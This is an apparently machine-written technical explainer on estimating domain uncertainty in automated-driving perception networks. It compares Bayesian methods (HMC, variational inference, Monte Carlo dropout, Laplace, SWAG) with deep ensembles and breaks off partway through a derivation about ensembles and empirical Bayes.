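# Ensembles and Bayesian inference for estimating domain uncertainty in driving perception

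## What is domain uncertainty, and why does a driving system need it?

Domain uncertainty is uncertainty about a prediction caused by input from conditions that the training data covered poorly or not at all. It is a particular concern for an automated vehicle's perception system, the software that turns camera, lidar and radar readings into a description of the road. This software consists largely of neural networks that learn from labelled recordings, and no set of recordings covers every city, season and kind of weather. A network trained only on clear summer days will still label every pixel in an image of a blizzard, and those labels will have the same form as if it had been trained on snow.

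Perception networks produce several kinds of output, each with its own score:

- **Semantic segmentation** assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. Its score is mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each class, the pixels that prediction and true labelling both give to it, divided by the pixels that either gives to it, averaged over the classes.
- **Object detection** draws boxes around things and attaches a class and a confidence to each. Its score is mean average precision (mAP, sometimes just AP): the share of reported boxes that are right, averaged over different shares of the real objects found, and then over the classes.
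- **Depth estimation** gives a distance for each pixel. Its score is root mean square error (RMSE): square the errors, average them and take the square root, so that lower is better.

### Domains and their limits

A domain is the set of conditions under which data are produced, such as the city, the weather, the time of day, the sensor, and whether the data come from a simulator or a real camera. Domain shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the inputs a system receives in use.

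Engineers also set limits on purpose by defining a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions they designed it to operate in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the industry standards association ASAM, gives the examples of a set of fixed shuttle routes through a town, among pedestrians and cyclists, and a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather.

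The operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a driving system is specified to operate in, can differ from the training domain, the conditions its training data covers. If the ODD permits rain but the training data contains only drizzle, a vehicle in a downpour is inside its ODD but outside its training domain.

Developers can respond to shift by widening the training data or by detecting the shift when it happens. Widening the data takes a lot of labour. In the Oxford thesis *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation*, Williams (2024) puts the time to label and check one image of Cityscapes, a standard street-scene dataset, at 1.5 hours, or 7,500 hours for all 5,000 images. Detection is part of the safety argument in any case. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle detects when its defined operating conditions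 no longer hold, and then hands control to a human driver or reaches a condition of minimum risk.

A US investigation of Tesla's FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, shows what can happen when detection fails. In March 2026 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, finished its preliminary evaluation and began a deeper engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The findings concern a detector of degraded camera performance, and they do not distinguish images that were unfamiliar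 to the network from images in which glare had wiped out the information.

### How a domain can change

Sometimes the objects stay the same but their appearance changes, as in fog or at night. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) tested a segmentation network that they had fine-tuned on the clear-weather part of ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in good and bad conditions. Its mIoU was 78.6 on clear images, 77.0 in snow and 57.8 at night, but rose to 83.5 in fog. Night remains difficult even for models adapted to bad weather. *ICM* (2026), which presents one such adaptation method, reports weaker results in severe darkness and suggests that confusion between classes such as sky and vegetation may be the cause.

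A domain can also shift when the mix of familiar things changes. A network trained in quiet suburbs may have seen cyclists only rarely, then meet dozens at every crossing in a city centre. When Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on all the weather conditions together, it surprisingly scored an AP of 53.0 in fog and only 32.3 in clear weather. They found that the clear images had smaller objects and more of the classes that are hard to detect. The mix probably explains much of the difference, so a change in accuracy is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a domain is.

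Finally, a scene may contain an object of a class that the network never trained on, such as a mattress on the motorway or a horse-drawn carriage. The network can only choose from its own list of classes, so any class it assigns to the object will be wrong. Research on this problem is usually called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. The main concern here is changed appearance and changed mix, though these cases can occur together on real roads, and many of the methods are the same.

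### Why a confident score can mislead

Most classification networks already output something that looks like a measure of certainty. For each pixel or box the network computes one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these values is the softmax score, which engineers commonly read as the network's confidence. If three classes have logits of 2, 0 and 0, the leading class scores 0.79. Tripling the logits to 6, 0 and 0 raises that score to 0.995. The score depends only on how far the leading class's logit is above the others, and it includes no separate check on whether the input resembles the training data.

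Training also encourages high confidence. Each label assigns a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the others, so, as Williams explains, the network can always reduce its training loss on a correctly classified example by making the logits larger. Ordinary training doesn't directly penalize high confidence on kinds of input missing from the training set.

Many vision networks use an activation function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If every pixel value is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually stays in one region, the lead of the top class grows in proportion to the factor, and the softmax score approaches 1. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence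 predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network. They also point out that real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs.

Evidence suggests that the softmax score works better in practice than its reputation implies. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) measured how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The plain softmax score reached between 75% and 99%, and methods built for the purpose typically added only 1% to 5%. They suggest that this is because a deep network filters its input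 for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of these features, or strange combinations of them, so the signals in the last layer are weaker and the softmax score falls.

When the softmax score failed in these tests, it was mainly because the unfamiliar image's last-layer features overlapped with those of a training image. One of the pairs that Pearce and colleagues used was handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which have little in common. A snowy street shares most of its features with a dry one, so it seems reasonable to expect more overlap in driving, and therefore more confident mistakes that nothing in the output distinguishes from confident correct answers.

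### Aleatoric, epistemic, distributional

A distant object on an ordinary street may appear as a blur a few pixels wide that could be a cyclist or a pedestrian. Even a network trained on thousands of similar blurs may be unable to decide, because the pixels do not show which it is. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input and remains even if one knows the right model. The correct output in this case gives the two classes equal probability. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön) gives the pixels along the edge of an object as another example.

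Suppose a network trained only on summer images is given a sharp photograph of a road under fresh snow. A human driver would find the road at once, but the network has learned from images of grey roads. Many different settings of its parameters would fit those images equally well and still produce quite different outputs for a white surface. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of these models is right, given the training data. Labelled images of snowy roads would reduce it, although it is disputed whether more data can always remove it. Those images would not make the smudge any clearer, because that takes a better sensor or a shorter distance.

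Many images contain both aleatoric and domain uncertainty. Williams lists fog and darkness as sources of aleatoric uncertainty because they hide information from any model, but a fair-weather training set also lacks examples of them. When Shapiro and colleagues added real images of all the bad conditions, including night, to the training data, the night score rose from 57.8 to 62.1. Most of the gap to the clear-weather score of 78.8 remained. Some of it may come from a small number of night images or from harder scenes, but lost information is also a likely reason, so a poor result at night is not in itself a sign of domain uncertainty.

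Researchers disagree on how to classify uncertainty caused by a new domain. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Malinin and Gales call it distributional uncertainty and treat it as a third kind, beside data uncertainty (aleatoric) and model uncertainty (epistemic). They separate the three because, they argue, a system should respond differently to each, for instance by collecting new training data when the distribution has changed. They acknowledge that the Bayesian framework counts distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty. Their *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) softens the division by using the term "knowledge uncertainty", with epistemic and distributional uncertainty as other names for it.

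Williams takes a third position, that distributional uncertainty is epistemic in theory but that in practice its type depends on the designer's choices. Suppose a network trained on paved streets is shown an unpaved forest track. If the designer's definition of "road" includes such tracks, more pictures of them will improve the network, and the uncertainty is epistemic. If the correct label is "unpaved road", a class the network does not have, no amount of data will let it predict that label, and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

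When appearance or mix changes but the classes stay fixed, this report follows the natural reading and treats domain uncertainty as epistemic. Domain uncertainty is then epistemic uncertainty caused by a change of domain. A network with too little training data can also have high epistemic uncertainty within its home domain.

### Asking many models

Standard training keeps one setting of the parameters and discards the others that would have fitted the data about as well. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described primarily to this neglect of parameter uncertainty. The remedy is to keep many plausible models, give them all the same input and check whether their predictions agree.

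Gustafsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy problem. They drew 1,000 noisy points from a sine curve, all between −3 and 3, and trained a network to predict both the curve and the size of the noise. The network did well inside that interval, but outside it the network still gave narrow error bands around a curve that was wrong. They then averaged the predictions of 1,000 networks, drawn by an approximate Bayesian method from those that were plausible given the data. These predictions were similar inside the interval but diverged outside it, so the error bands widened there.

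In classification, we have to look at the models' individual answers as well as their average. Suppose four models label one pixel of the distant smudge, and each gives 50% cyclist and 50% pedestrian. The same four models label a patch of snow, and two are almost certain that it is road while the other two are almost certain that it is sidewalk. The average is an even split in both cases, but the models disagree only about the snow. That disagreement is the sign of epistemic uncertainty, and later formulas measure it using entropy.

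All of this depends on models that agree near the training data and disagree farther from it. Malinin and Gales describe this as the aim of Bayesian approaches, but warn that it is hard to guarantee for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

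## How do Bayesian methods produce a range of predictions?

A Bayesian method starts with a probability for every possible setting of a network's parameters and uses the training data to revise those probabilities. Settings that fit the data well become more probable. The prediction for a new image is then an average of the predictions from many settings.

### From Bayes' rule to a prediction

Write θ for the network's parameters, most of which are its weights, and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability distribution over θ once the data are known:

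p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ

Here p(D|θ), the likelihood, is the probability that a network with parameters θ assigns to the labels in the training set. The prior, p(θ), is the probability of θ before any data are observed. The integral in the denominator adds up the numerator over all possible parameters, so that the posterior integrates to one.

For a new image x, the probability of an answer y is the predictive distribution:

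p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Suppose that only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that they gave a pixel a 90%, 80% and 10% chance of being road. The predictive probability of road would be 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02, or 71%. Real networks have far too many settings for such a sum, so practical methods draw M settings at random from the posterior and take a plain average:

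p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x,θₘ)

The M separate predictions are the range that this section is about, and their spread is the disagreement.

Drawing samples from the posterior is the hard part. A computer can easily work out the numerator of Bayes' rule for any single θ, but the denominator is an integral with one dimension for each parameter, often tens of millions of them, and no formula solves it. The posterior of a large network also has many separate peaks. Practical methods therefore either draw samples without computing the integral or replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually written q(θ).

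Most engineers already use a prior in the form of weight decay, a standard training penalty that adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the loss. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux* that this is the same as assuming a Gaussian prior centred on zero. A stronger penalty means a narrower prior. Training with weight decay then finds a peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

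The prior matters most where the training data provide little information. For example, a weight might affect the output only when the image contains snow. If the training set has no snow, every value of this weight fits the data equally well, and its posterior is the same as its prior. How much the sampled models' predictions differ on a snowy road would then depend on the prior, an assumption made before training.

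Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the choice of prior made little difference. A wide range of prior widths gave better results than ordinary training, and three shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews. They concluded that the network's architecture matters more. However, they measured this on test data from the same domain as the training data, where the prior has the least influence.

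### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape whose low ground is high posterior probability. The procedure is:

1. Start at some setting of the parameters and give the particle a random push.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps. Each step needs the gradient of the loss over the entire training set.
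3. Accept or reject the end point by a rule that corrects for the error of using finite steps.
4. Record the current setting as a sample, and push again.

These steps don't require the difficult integral because they use only ratios and slopes of the posterior. If the sampler runs long enough, its samples come from the true posterior.

Unfortunately, HMC takes a great deal of computing time. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on a small 20-layer network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny labelled photographs, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains (independent runs from different starting points) and kept 240 samples from each. The experiment needed as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They also had to replace batch normalization, which makes the output for one image depend on the others processed with it,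 and swap ReLU for a smoother activation function. They call HMC impractical for most realistic uses and offer it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

Even the reference samples may be inaccurate. When Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain with the other two combined, the most probable class was the same for 94% of the test images. The figure should have been close to 100% if every chain had fully explored the posterior. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used these samples as a reference but acknowledged that critics had questioned them for this reason.

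### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior by training instead of sampling. The designer picks a simple family of distributions q(θ), and training finds the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

We can't compute the KL divergence from q to the posterior directly, since it contains the unknown integral. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, set out the standard way around this. The logarithm of the integral equals the KL divergence plus a second quantity, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The integral is a fixed number, so raising the ELBO must lower the divergence by the same amount. And the ELBO contains only things that a computer can estimate:

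ELBO = E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term is higher when networks drawn from q fit the training data well. The second term penalizes differences between q and the prior.

The usual choice for q is an independent Gaussian for each weight, known as the mean-field approximation. Each weight w is replaced by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of parameters. On every pass, the computer draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets w = μ + σε. Gradient descent can adjust μ and σ because all the randomness is in ε. The whole network must be trained this way, which is often unstable for large networks. After training, sampling is easy because it only requires running the network repeatedly with new values of ε.

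Treating the weights as independent can make a network's predictions ignore the training data. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted a wavy curve to 500 noisy points using networks with one hidden layer. With 1,000 or more hidden units and a sigmoid activation function, the mean-field predictions collapsed to what the prior alone would have given. ReLU networks did not have this problem. Letting the weights depend on one another would have avoided the independence assumption, but Sheinkman and Wade estimate that it would have taken at least a hundred times longer than HMC.

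Still, mean-field inference with ReLU did well in the other tests, giving more realistic error bands than HMC. HMC's bands were too narrow, possibly because the chains explored the posterior poorly. Going from one hidden layer to six also multiplied HMC's running time by more than 15 with ReLU and by more than 30 with the sigmoid.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was invented to stop networks from memorizing their training data. On each training pass, it sets random units to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends.

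Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on after training. The vehicle's computer would run the same image through the network T times, dropping a different random set of units each time, then average the T outputs and measure their spread. A network that already uses dropout needs no changes or retraining. The T passes can also run in parallel if the hardware has enough capacity.

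Their argument for calling this Bayesian is that dropout is a form of variational inference. Let M be a layer's trained weight matrix and z a list of random zeros and ones, one for each unit feeding into the layer. Dropout replaces M with

W = M · diag(z)

which wipes out the columns belonging to the missing units. The simple distribution q is then the set of all such thinned networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimizes the KL divergence between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts probabilities directly on functions.

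Many vision networks have no dropout, or have it only near the output, so someone has to add it and retrain the network. In a recent example from another field, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a network with a dropout layer after every batch normalization step and otherwise trained it as usual.

### The argument over the dropout rate

The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that a person, rather than the data, decides how large the spread will be. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a very simple network whose output is the sum of K weights, each of which drops out with probability r. If training fits this network to target values that average ȳ, the variance of its output settles at

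K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K − K r + r)²

This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data. With 500 weights and targets averaging 10, a dropout rate of 0.2 gives a variance of 0.050, while a rate of 0.5 gives 0.199, about four times as much. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 targets. At a rate of 0.2, the measured variance was 0.058 for one set of targets and 0.076 for a much noisier set. They attributed this difference to sampling.

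The ȳ² in the formula would be a problem for depth estimation because, in a network like this, doubling the estimated distance quadruples the variance, regardless of how familiar the scene is. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar scaling in a somewhat larger nonlinear network. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout can weaken the effect.

A related proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that, for networks of any architecture, copying every training example many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A true posterior would become narrower, because each copy counts as further evidence under Bayes' rule. The paper describes the case as somewhat contrived, but it shows a flaw in dropout with a fixed dropout rate, which is that more data need not reduce the spread.

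Defenders reply that the dropout rate doesn't have to be arbitrary. The simplest way to choose it is a grid search, which trains a network at each of several rates and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. For the astronomical spectra, accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%. The best rate varies by task, though. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 but badly for a larger network on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, where 0.05 was better. Retraining a large vision network for every candidate rate takes a lot of computation, and even more if each layer has its own rate.

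Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had the network learn its own dropout rate. Gradient descent can't normally adjust the rate, because each unit is either on or off, which leaves no slope to follow. They replaced the on/off switch with a number that is usually close to 0 or 1 and changes smoothly with the rate. They also restored a term of the ELBO that makes no difference when the rate is fixed. This term pulls the rate towards 0.5, but less strongly as the training set grows, so more data lead to less dropout. In a test on artificial data, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000.

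Gal and colleagues also tested learned dropout rates on CamVid, a small dataset of road scenes. The segmentation network's intersection over union was 67.4 with learned rates and 67.2 with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, so accuracy barely improved. The better calibration and the time saved for engineers were more useful. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes another method for finding the rate.

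Learning the rate lets the spread respond to the amount of data, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible spread in a new domain, because the rate is learned from the old one. To detect domain shift, though, a system mainly needs a larger spread for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. If a poorly chosen rate only scaled every spread by the same factor, unfamiliar images would still have the larger spread, and engineers would only have to adjust the alarm threshold.

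### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network as it is and measures how sharply the loss rises around its weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits MacKay with the first extensive study of the method for neural networks, in 1992.

Let L(θ) be the training loss, including weight decay, and θ* the trained solution. The loss is flat at θ*, so close by it looks like a bowl:

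L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the bowl's curvature in each direction. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), and substituting the bowl for L(θ) gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. With a single parameter, a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 1/4, while a flatter bowl with a curvature of 0.04 gives a variance of 25 because the data hardly constrain the parameter.

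The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with 10 million parameters would need 100 trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues review several ways to shrink it. One is to keep only the diagonal, which ignores all links between parameters. Kronecker factorization is less drastic. It treats each layer separately and stores its block of the matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices. Another option is to apply the approximation only to the last layer and hold the others fixed, as in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that last-layer versions have performed about as well as those covering the entire network.

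The network doesn't need retraining, but computing the curvature requires the training data. To predict, one draws sets of parameters from the Gaussian and runs the network with each set. Daxberger and colleagues warn that this can work poorly with the usual approximations of the Hessian. The remedy is to replace the network with a linear approximation around θ*, which turns the Gaussian over parameters into a Gaussian over outputs. The linear approximation is exact for the last-layer version.

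The last-layer version has a weakness for driving. If a snowy road and a dry road produce the same features just before the last layer, every sampled last layer will make the same prediction for both, so the spread can't reveal the snow. *Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that signs of a shift often lie in the simpler features that earlier layers compute. It adds that few people use Laplace for semantic segmentation, because adapting the networks isn't straightforward.

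### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian around one solution, but it gets the shape from the path of training instead of the curvature. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). They start with a trained network and continue training at a constant, fairly high learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around the region of good solutions.

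About once per pass through the data, the computer updates two running averages for each weight, one of its value and one of its square. The first gives the centre of the Gaussian, and the two together give each weight's variance. The computer also saves how far the weights were from their average at each of the last K recordings. These K deviations show which weights tend to move together, which the individual variances can't. A sample is then

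θ = θ̄ + (1/√2) Σ^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K−1))) D̂ z₂

where θ̄ is the average, Σ the diagonal matrix of variances, D̂ the table of saved deviations, and z₁ and z₂ lists of standard normal random numbers. The extra cost during training is small, but storage comes to K + 2 sets of weights. If the network uses batch normalization, its statistics need updating after every draw. It would therefore make sense to prepare a few samples in advance rather than draw them on the road.

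An earlier theory gave conditions under which the distribution of the weights along their training path matches the posterior. Maddox and colleagues show that these conditions do not hold for deep networks, so the case for SWAG is mostly empirical. When they plotted the posterior along the main directions of the path, the fitted Gaussian closely followed the posterior's shape.

### Converting a network that already works

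A developer with a trained and tested network may not want to start again. Laplace is one option. Franchi and colleagues offer another, the Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network (ABNN), which adds noise to the normalization layers that most modern networks contain. Such a layer rescales its input h using a mean m and a standard deviation s, then applies two learned settings, γ and β. ABNN changes the calculation to

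output = γ (1 + ε) (h − m)/s + β

where ε is fresh standard normal noise on each pass. Only γ and β need retraining, and only for a few passes through the data. The method makes three or four copies of the network in this way. To stop the copies from ending up the same, each one has a random selection of classes that count five or seven times as much in its loss. Predictions average over both the copies and the noise.

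Training ABNN on CIFAR-10 took 2.0 hours, including 1.7 for the original network. Training a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts, took 6.8 hours. On StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes, some containing strange objects, ABNN left segmentation accuracy almost unchanged (an mIoU of 53.8 against 53.9). It raised the AUROC for detecting the strange objects from 86.6% to 88.4%, slightly above the deep ensemble's 87.9%. This test covers unknown objects, so it doesn't show how well ABNN handles familiar objects in fog. Franchi and colleagues also found that the ABNN copies differed from one another less than the members of a deep ensemble did.

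Müller and colleagues use a different source of randomness, called stochastic depth. Many current networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction F(x) to its input x. Stochastic depth multiplies the correction by a random b that is either 0 or 1:

output = x + b F(x)

When b is 0, the signal skips the block, so the network still works with some of its blocks missing. Like dropout, skipping blocks was first used to help with training. Monte Carlo stochastic depth also does it when the network makes predictions, so each pass uses a different selection of blocks.

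The method requires some fine-tuning. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned all of one pretrained object detector for 12 passes through the data, and only the modified layers of two others for 20 passes. With less fine-tuning, the detectors became fragile and tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01. The Bayesian justification is also loose. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the KL term of the ELBO isn't properly defined, because q allows only a finite number of networks while the prior is continuous, and they use ordinary weight decay in its place. The drop rate is again chosen by hand.

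### One solution among many

Laplace, SWAG and the usual form of variational inference all describe the neighbourhood of a single solution. Monte Carlo dropout also uses one set of trained weights, although each pattern of dropped units is a separate point in its distribution. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) calls the resulting peaks an artefact of the design, because they appear even when the true posterior has only one.

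The true posterior of a large network has many regions of high probability. Some are trivial copies of each other, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged. Others contain networks that solve the task differently. For example, one network might recognize road mainly by its texture, and another by its position in the image. Small changes to the weights of the texture-based network will probably produce networks that also rely on texture, and these may all fail on snow.

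Izmailov and colleagues took three samples from one HMC chain and plotted the posterior on the plane through them. The samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks. The team expects that a single Gaussian would miss a large share of the good solutions.

One fix is to repeat the procedure from several random starting points and pool the samples. Seligmann and colleagues did this with SWAG, dropout and other methods, and compared the predictions with those of HMC on CIFAR-10. Pooling brought every method closer to HMC, but even a single SWAG or dropout model was closer than a deep ensemble, which covers several solutions but keeps only one point at each. Covering many regions is apparently not enough if the method ignores the spread within each one. A poor approximation of one region can also be farther from HMC than several single points are. Izmailov and colleagues had found that the mean-field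 approximation chose the same top class as HMC on 88.8% of test images, compared with 91.5% for a deep ensemble. Both comparisons depend on the disputed HMC samples, and a method close to HMC can still be wrong in a new domain, where HMC's own accuracy was surprisingly poor.

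## How do ensembles do so, and when do they work with any model?

An ensemble is a set of models that all make a prediction for the same input. The simplest way to build one from neural networks is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the results. This is called a deep ensemble, and it requires no explicit prior, no sampling from a posterior and no new kind of layer.

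### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Make M copies of the network and give each one its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order.
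4. Give each new input to all M networks and take a plain average of their outputs, as with samples from a posterior.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds slightly altered training images designed to raise the loss. It helped on some datasets, but they did not consider it strictly necessary.

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that 70% of the blurred shapes of a certain kind are pedestrians and the rest are cyclists. A network that predicts "70% pedestrian" for these shapes has an average loss of 0.61, and predicting 90% raises the loss to 0.76. Each member therefore learns to estimate aleatoric uncertainty by itself, and the differences between members add the epistemic part.

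The usual loss for depth estimation, squared error, says nothing about uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead have each network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and train it with the loss

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true value. The variance of the whole ensemble is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. For example, suppose two networks put a car at 30 m and 40 m, each with a variance of 4. The ensemble's estimate is 35 m with a variance of 4 + 25 = 29, and the 25 comes entirely from disagreement.

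Averaging also tends to improve the prediction itself. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains that the usual losses are convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average loss. If two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their cross-entropy losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. This is lower than the average loss but higher than the better network's, because convexity doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will match its best member.

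On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten. Most of the improvement came from the first five networks.

Older ensembles often used bagging, which trains each member on a different random resample of the training data. A resample of the same size as the original, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Deep networks usually benefit from more data, and random starting weights and shuffling already made the members different enough.

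### Why different starts lead to different solutions

Training moves a network's weights downhill on the loss in small steps. The loss has many separate low regions, or basins, which correspond to the peaks of the posterior. Where a run ends depends on its starting weights and on the order in which it sees the data. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), the members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different basins. If the loss were shaped like a single bowl, every run would end at the same lowest point and the ensemble would be M copies of one network.

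In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared both the weights and the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10, because networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. The weights of two networks trained from different starting points were almost at right angles, so they had essentially nothing in common. The networks also gave many images different labels. By contrast, copies of one network saved at different points in a single training run mostly gave the same labels.

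They then made variants of a trained network by applying dropout, moving the weights in random directions, or drawing new weights from one of two kinds of Gaussian fitted to weights from the end of training, much as SWAG does. All the variants made predictions similar to the original network's.

A less accurate network disagrees with others more often simply because it makes more random mistakes. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues divided each network's rate of disagreement by its error rate. Independently trained networks still had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than the variants, and the advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

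The basins can be connected. Fort and colleagues review earlier work in which the loss rose sharply along a straight line between two solutions but stayed low along certain curved paths. The predictions changed considerably along those paths, so a connected region of good solutions can contain networks that predict quite different things.

This explains why the members differ, but they may not differ more on a snowy road than on a dry one, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes.

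### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their ensemble method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is right and averages over them only because we don't yet know which. They argued that an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help when none of the candidates is right.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, replied that this description applies to some ensembles but not to deep ensembles, whose members all have the same design and fit the same data. If there were enough data to identify a single solution, the members would all converge on it, as a posterior would.

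Their other argument is that a driving system needs the posterior to compute a predictive distribution, and can average the predictions of only a few networks to estimate it. Two networks that predict nearly the same thing are largely redundant in that average, so it is better to take one network from each of several basins than many from the same basin.

Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem, for which 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a nearly exact answer. A deep ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than mean-field variational inference did. The variational method was extremely overconfident in the gaps between clusters of training points, where a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs most needs to be uncertain.

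Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, describe a deep ensemble as approximating the posterior with M equally weighted spikes, each at a local peak. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that two runs may reach the same peak, and that some peaks may be far more probable than others even though the ensemble weights them equally. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* notes that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, but that ensemble methods guaranteed to converge to it have not beaten plain deep ensembles in practice.

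A newer argument is that the averaging is exactly Bayesian, but with an unusual prior. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, rely on empirical Bayes, in which the training data also determine the prior. Suppose the prior π(θ) is zero everywhere except at the M trained networks, and that all of them fit the data equally well, with likelihood c. Then

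π(θ|D) ∝ π(θ) p(D|θ) = c π(θ)

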